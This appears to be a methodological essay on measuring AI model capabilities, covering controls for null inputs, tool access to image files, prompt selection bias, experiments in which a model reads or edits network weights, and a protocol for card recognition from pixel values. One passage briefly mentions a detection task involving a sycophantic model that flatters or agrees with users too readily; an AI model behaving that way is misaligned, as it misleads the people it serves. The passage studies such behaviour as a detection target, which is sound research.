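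Another check is to make a similar change that shouldn't work. To find its edit, Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one in each pair reasoning productively and the other going round in circles. It averaged Qwen's internal states over each kind of text and took the difference, scaled to length one, as the "loop direction" u. It then changed lists of weights, w, in two layers:

new w = w − α(u·w)u

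When α is 1, the edited weights no longer push the model's internal state along u, and larger values push it the opposite way. According to the released logs, which Barry examined, the edit with α = 1 raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%, while an edit along a random direction gave only 12.5%. The choice of direction mattered, unlike the choice of image regions in HINT and SCR, where random regions worked just as well.

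Barry also found a loop direction without using a language model, by running a simple repetition detector on Qwen's output. An edit based on that direction scored 47.8% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same comparison. This is further evidence that Qwen already had the ability, since a much cruder method brought out nearly as much of it.

### Tools that reach the image another way

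Giving a model tools changes what counts as a null input. For example, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a version of a benchmark of questions about scientific images, lets models run code and inspect the images. The company runs each of the 161 tasks three times.

One task is to estimate the mass of the protein at spot 22 in an image of a gel, a sheet on which proteins have separated by size. GPT-6 Astra opened and enlarged the image and correctly answered 40–50 kilodaltons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got the same answer using code that located the faint spot 172 pixels from the top, compared its position with the marks on the scale, and calculated a mass of about 48.7 kilodaltons.

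A program could make that last calculation from the pixel positions alone. Artificial Analysis also discusses models that interpret images without native vision, that is, without their own image encoder. Such a model can open the file with code, measure colours and positions, and reason about the numbers. So removing the encoder or leaving the picture out of the prompt does not create a null input if the file is still in the model's working folder.

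Four conditions separate the possible routes.

| Can the model view the image? | Can its code read the file? | What the score includes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Everything the model and its tools can do together |
| Yes | No | The encoder and priors |
| No | Yes | Measurement by code and priors |
| No | No | Priors alone |

For the last condition, evaluators have to delete the image file or replace it with another task's image under the same name. They should also remove captions and thumbnails, block web searches that could find a copy, and log every file the model opens.

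Inspecting an image repeatedly doesn't guarantee that a model uses the right part of it. Grok 4.7 viewed images of the gel 20 times and still answered 50–70 kilodaltons. Artificial Analysis suggests that the model relied on the printed label and its pointer instead of the spot. The label sits at about 53 kilodaltons on the scale.

### Picking the best of many attempts

Evaluators usually try more than one prompt, and some prompts will do better by luck. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 100 two-option questions, and the model guesses every time. The average score will be about 50%, but the best prompt will score about 59%. To avoid reporting an inflated score, they can choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on a separate set.

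In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) applied this rule to an experiment with handwritten digits. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the weights of a small image classifier and revised them over 50 rounds. After each round, it received the classifier's results on 10,000 training images, but never those on the 10,000 test images. Three complete runs scored 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% on the test images. The repeats show that luck could easily move a single run's score by a few points.

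Takehi and colleagues did the Qwen experiment only once for each amount of feedback. Maier points out that Astra's edit scored 48.1% on MATH-500 when Astra could run Qwen 50 times, but only 14.1% when it could run Qwen 25 times. Without repeats of the experiment, it's hard to tell how much of that difference came from the extra feedback.

When researchers try several set-ups, one is more likely to succeed by luck if the tests are small. In another experiment by Takehi and colleagues, Astra had to identify a sycophantic model, one that flatters or agrees with users too readily. It failed in all four attempts when given only the models' weights. The researchers then let it see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice, and it picked the sycophantic model in all three pairs. Maier notes that guessing would get all three right one time in eight. If researchers tried two set-ups with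 three pairs each, guessing would produce at least one perfect result 23% of the time, and with five set-ups, 49% of the time. Takehi and colleagues reported the failed set-up, so readers can take it into account.

Repeated attempts at the same question have a similar effect. In VIALS-AA, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once in three runs, but only 45% in all three. The higher figure is relevant if a user can try several times and recognise a good answer, but it is weaker evidence of perception, because a single success in three runs may be a guess.

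### Naming a game from a network's weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues also reported that Astra could tell what some networks do from their raw weights. They trained four small networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10-by-10 grid. They gave Astra each network's weights as text, with no tools, and it named all four games. It also named the shapes that three small image generators had learned to draw. As in visual question answering, a model taking this test might answer from something other than the input.

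Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, found that the four game prompts were identical apart from the weights. The question in each was which game the network had learned to play, with no list of candidates. The prompts therefore work like a matched set of images that share one question but each have a different right answer.

A model that ignored the weights would have a fixed probability of naming each game, the same in every conversation. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, it would get all four games right in four separate conversations, one per game, with probability p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. The four probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the product is largest when each is a quarter, which gives 1 in 256. The table compares this limit with some other ways of guessing.

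| How the model guesses | Chance of four correct answers |
|---|---|
| Matches four known games to four networks in one conversation | 1 in 24 |
| Picks evenly from four known games in each conversation | 1 in 256 |
| Picks evenly from 20 well-known games | 1 in 160,000 |
| Says Breakout 40% of the time, Pong 30%, Pac-Man 10% and Freeway 1% | About 1 in 8,300 |

The last two rows are closer to the actual test, because the first row doesn't apply to separate conversations and Astra had no list of candidates. Priors alone are unlikely to explain Astra's answers.

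That conclusion would be weaker if the researchers had tried other games and reported only the successes. They released complete logs of the reported experiments, including the prompts and replies, but these can't rule out unreported ones. Willison's replication helps more. He ran the same prompts on Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and it named Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man. The Freeway run hadn't finished when he published.

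Four correct answers are still too few to estimate reliably how often Astra would be right on other networks of this kind. If its true accuracy were only 47%, it would get all four right about one time in 20. To get 40 out of 40 that often, it would need a true accuracy of about 93%.

The critics mostly object to how easy the task was. The network has five inputs for each grid cell, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", for a total of 500. Each input has 32 weights in the first layer, so these make up 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) turns these weights into maps with three lines of code. For each input, the code takes the square root of the sum of the 32 squared weights, which measures how strongly the network responds to that input.

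The map of the agent for Breakout has a line of high values along the bottom, where the paddle moves, and the one for Pac-Man shows the maze. Goedecke thinks most people would recognise at least three of the games from these maps, though a commenter he cites disagrees. Showing unlabelled maps to people who hadn't read about the experiment would settle the disagreement.

The labels alone can't reveal the answer, because they are the same in all four prompts. But Astra can use them to decide where to look. Its answers are therefore good evidence that it used the weights, but weak evidence that it could work out what an unlabelled network computes.

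Maier makes a similar objection about the shapes. The last layer of each image generator connects directly to pixels, so its weights already look a lot like the shape. Astra drew outlines, whereas the generators produce filled shapes. Astra may have described a pattern in the weights without working out what the network would draw.

The strongest evidence that Astra can do more than name familiar patterns comes from a different experiment, in which it repaired a network. The network controlled a car that had to back up before jumping a ramp, and it failed all 256 attempts. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights without using tools, and the edited network succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. A prior about what the weights probably contain would not be enough to produce a working edit. However, this was one edit to one network, and a random edit of the same size would be a useful control.

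Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, adds that only the experiments on small networks tested whether Astra could read raw weights without tools. In the Qwen experiment, Astra used tools, writing Python programs and running the model on practice problems, so its success there shouldn't count as evidence of what it can do without them. The same logs record which tools Astra used, and an audit of all 1,125 of its turns found none beyond those each experiment allowed.

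A larger version of the game test could include these controls.

| Change to the prompt | What should happen if Astra relies on the weights and their layout |
|---|---|
| Keep the labels but remove the weights | Astra can only guess |
| Use weights from an untrained network | Astra can't identify a game |
| Reorder the 32 first-layer units, together with their outgoing weights | The answer stays the same |
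| Assign the weights to grid cells at random | Astra can no longer recognise the game |
| Swap the labels "agent" and "moving objects" | Astra's description of the game changes |
| Replace the labels with numbers | Accuracy may fall, which shows how much the labels helped |

The reordering in the third row doesn't change what the network computes, because the next layer sums the contributions of all 32 units, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Running the first control many times would replace the invented guessing rates of 40%, 30%, 10% and 1% with measured ones.

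### Recognising a card from pixel values

The weight experiments inspired a test closer to vision. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, picked a playing card at random, the jack of spades, and made an image of it 100 pixels wide and 150 high. They wrote the red, green and blue values of every pixel, 45,000 numbers, to a text file without the header that would have given the image's dimensions. They asked Astra to read the file and say what it was, without using other tools.

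Astra recognised the numbers as image data. When Eam and Skye asked what the image might be, its best guess was the jack of spades. It gave the same answer for a second version that was 94 pixels wide. Astra received the numbers as text, so it did not use the image encoder. A file that a model can read as text therefore gives it another way to access the image, even without code to process the file.

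The prompt did not mention cards, so the model is unlikely to have guessed "playing card" by luck. The evidence that it identified this particular card is weaker, and Astra's reply expressed less confidence about the rank and suit. The reply described black corner markings and a colourful central design repeated upside down. Six cards in a standard deck fit that description (the jack, queen and king of spades and of clubs), so a random choice among them would be right one time in six. The second test adds little evidence because it used the same card, and a model that tends to guess one particular card would repeat that guess.

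Eam and Skye used the narrower image to check that Astra hadn't just tried a round number for the width, but that image may have contained a different clue. The bitmap format pads each row to a multiple of four bytes. A row of 100 pixels takes 300 bytes and needs no padding, but a row of 94 takes 282, so the format adds two bytes, usually zeros. If the text file included these bytes, they marked the end of every row. Writing only the pixel values to the file would remove the clue.

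The mix of colours may also help identify the card. To test this, researchers can shuffle the pixels, keeping each pixel's three values together. If Astra still answers "jack of spades", it didn't need their arrangement. Listing the pixels column by column should not change the answer. Neither should listing them from last to first, which turns the picture upside down but hardly changes a jack. No change to a single card's pixels can rule out that the answer is a favourite guess, so researchers also need to test many cards.

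### Images in safety evaluations

Some evaluations of dangerous capabilities include images. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, uses them in questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. To judge the risk from a model, evaluators don't need to know whether a correct answer came from the image or from general knowledge, because the advice is equally useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Deleting the questions that models can answer without the image would lower the score but not the risk.

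However, not every prior counts towards risk. A real user has no list of answer options, no hint from an evaluator and no set of training questions with the same answer patterns. A model that depends on these would be less useful outside the test, though it would still have its knowledge of virology.

Evaluators who make a claim about perception, for instance that a model can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, also need to test the model with the images withheld. Suppose two models both score 45% on a laboratory test with the images, but one scores 40% without them and the other 15%. The models look equally risky if only their scores with the images are compared, but the first needs the images for few of its correct answers, so the test is poor evidence that it can read them.

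The difference also matters for safeguards, because blocking image uploads would barely reduce the first model's score but might reduce the second's by 30 points. The reduction would probably be smaller in real use, where a person could describe the photograph in words. Evaluators can measure how much such descriptions help by replacing each image with one written by someone who has seen neither the question nor the answer.

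Refusals can distort this comparison, as in any blind test, so evaluators should report them separately and use both guess mode and mirage mode.

### A worked protocol

Suppose evaluators want to test whether a model can identify playing cards from pixel values written as text, without running code. The following plan uses five decks with newly drawn designs, one for choosing a prompt and four for the test.

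1. **Make matched pairs.** Pair the cards that have the same rank and colour but different suits, such as the jack of spades with the jack of clubs. Each deck gives 26 pairs, so the four test decks give 104 pairs, or 208 cards. A program that inferred the rank from the amount of black on a card would still have to guess the suit. Use the same image size throughout, and remove headers, padding and informative file names.

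2. **Choose the prompt.** Try up to ten prompts on the first deck and keep the one that completes the most pairs. Write down the prompt and all the rules below before using the other decks.

3. **Run the main test.** Put the pixel values of each card in a separate conversation, with all tools turned off. A pair counts only if the model gives the right rank and suit for both cards. A program that can't tell the suits apart will complete at most 26 of the 104 pairs on average, and will reach 41 less than one time in a thousand. The model passes if it completes at least 41. A model that completes half of all such pairs in the long run would pass about 99% of the time, but one that completes 40% would pass only about 59% of the time, so a near miss is inconclusive.

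4. **Scramble the pixels.** Repeat the test with each card's pixels in a random order. The model should complete at least 21 more pairs with the real files than with the scrambled ones. If the two versions were equally informative, luck would produce a gap that large at most about two times in a thousand. If the gap is smaller, the evaluators shouldn't claim that the model uses the arrangement of the pixels.

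5. **Change the format.** Repeat the test with the pixels listed column by column. If the model completes at least 21 fewer pairs than in the main test, limit the claim to images listed row by row.

6. **Investigate a failure.** If the model fails the main test, first show it the cards as ordinary images. If it identifies fewer than 198 of the 208, the designs may be too unusual for a fair test. Otherwise, repeat the pixel test and name the two cards in the pair as options. Random choice would still complete a quarter of the pairs, so the threshold remains 41. Passing this version and the scrambled control would show that the model can extract the difference between the suits, although the open question didn't bring it out. Failing would mean only that these methods didn't find the capability.

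7. **Add fine-tuning if prompting fails.** Fine-tune one copy of the model on the real pixel files from several further decks, and a twin on scrambled versions of the same files. Test both on four new decks, the first copy with real files and the twin with scrambled ones. The first copy should complete at least 41 pairs, and at least 21 more than the twin. This would show that the model can learn to use the arrangement of the pixels. To claim that the capability was latent, the evaluators would also need to show that the same training fails on a comparable model that lacks it.
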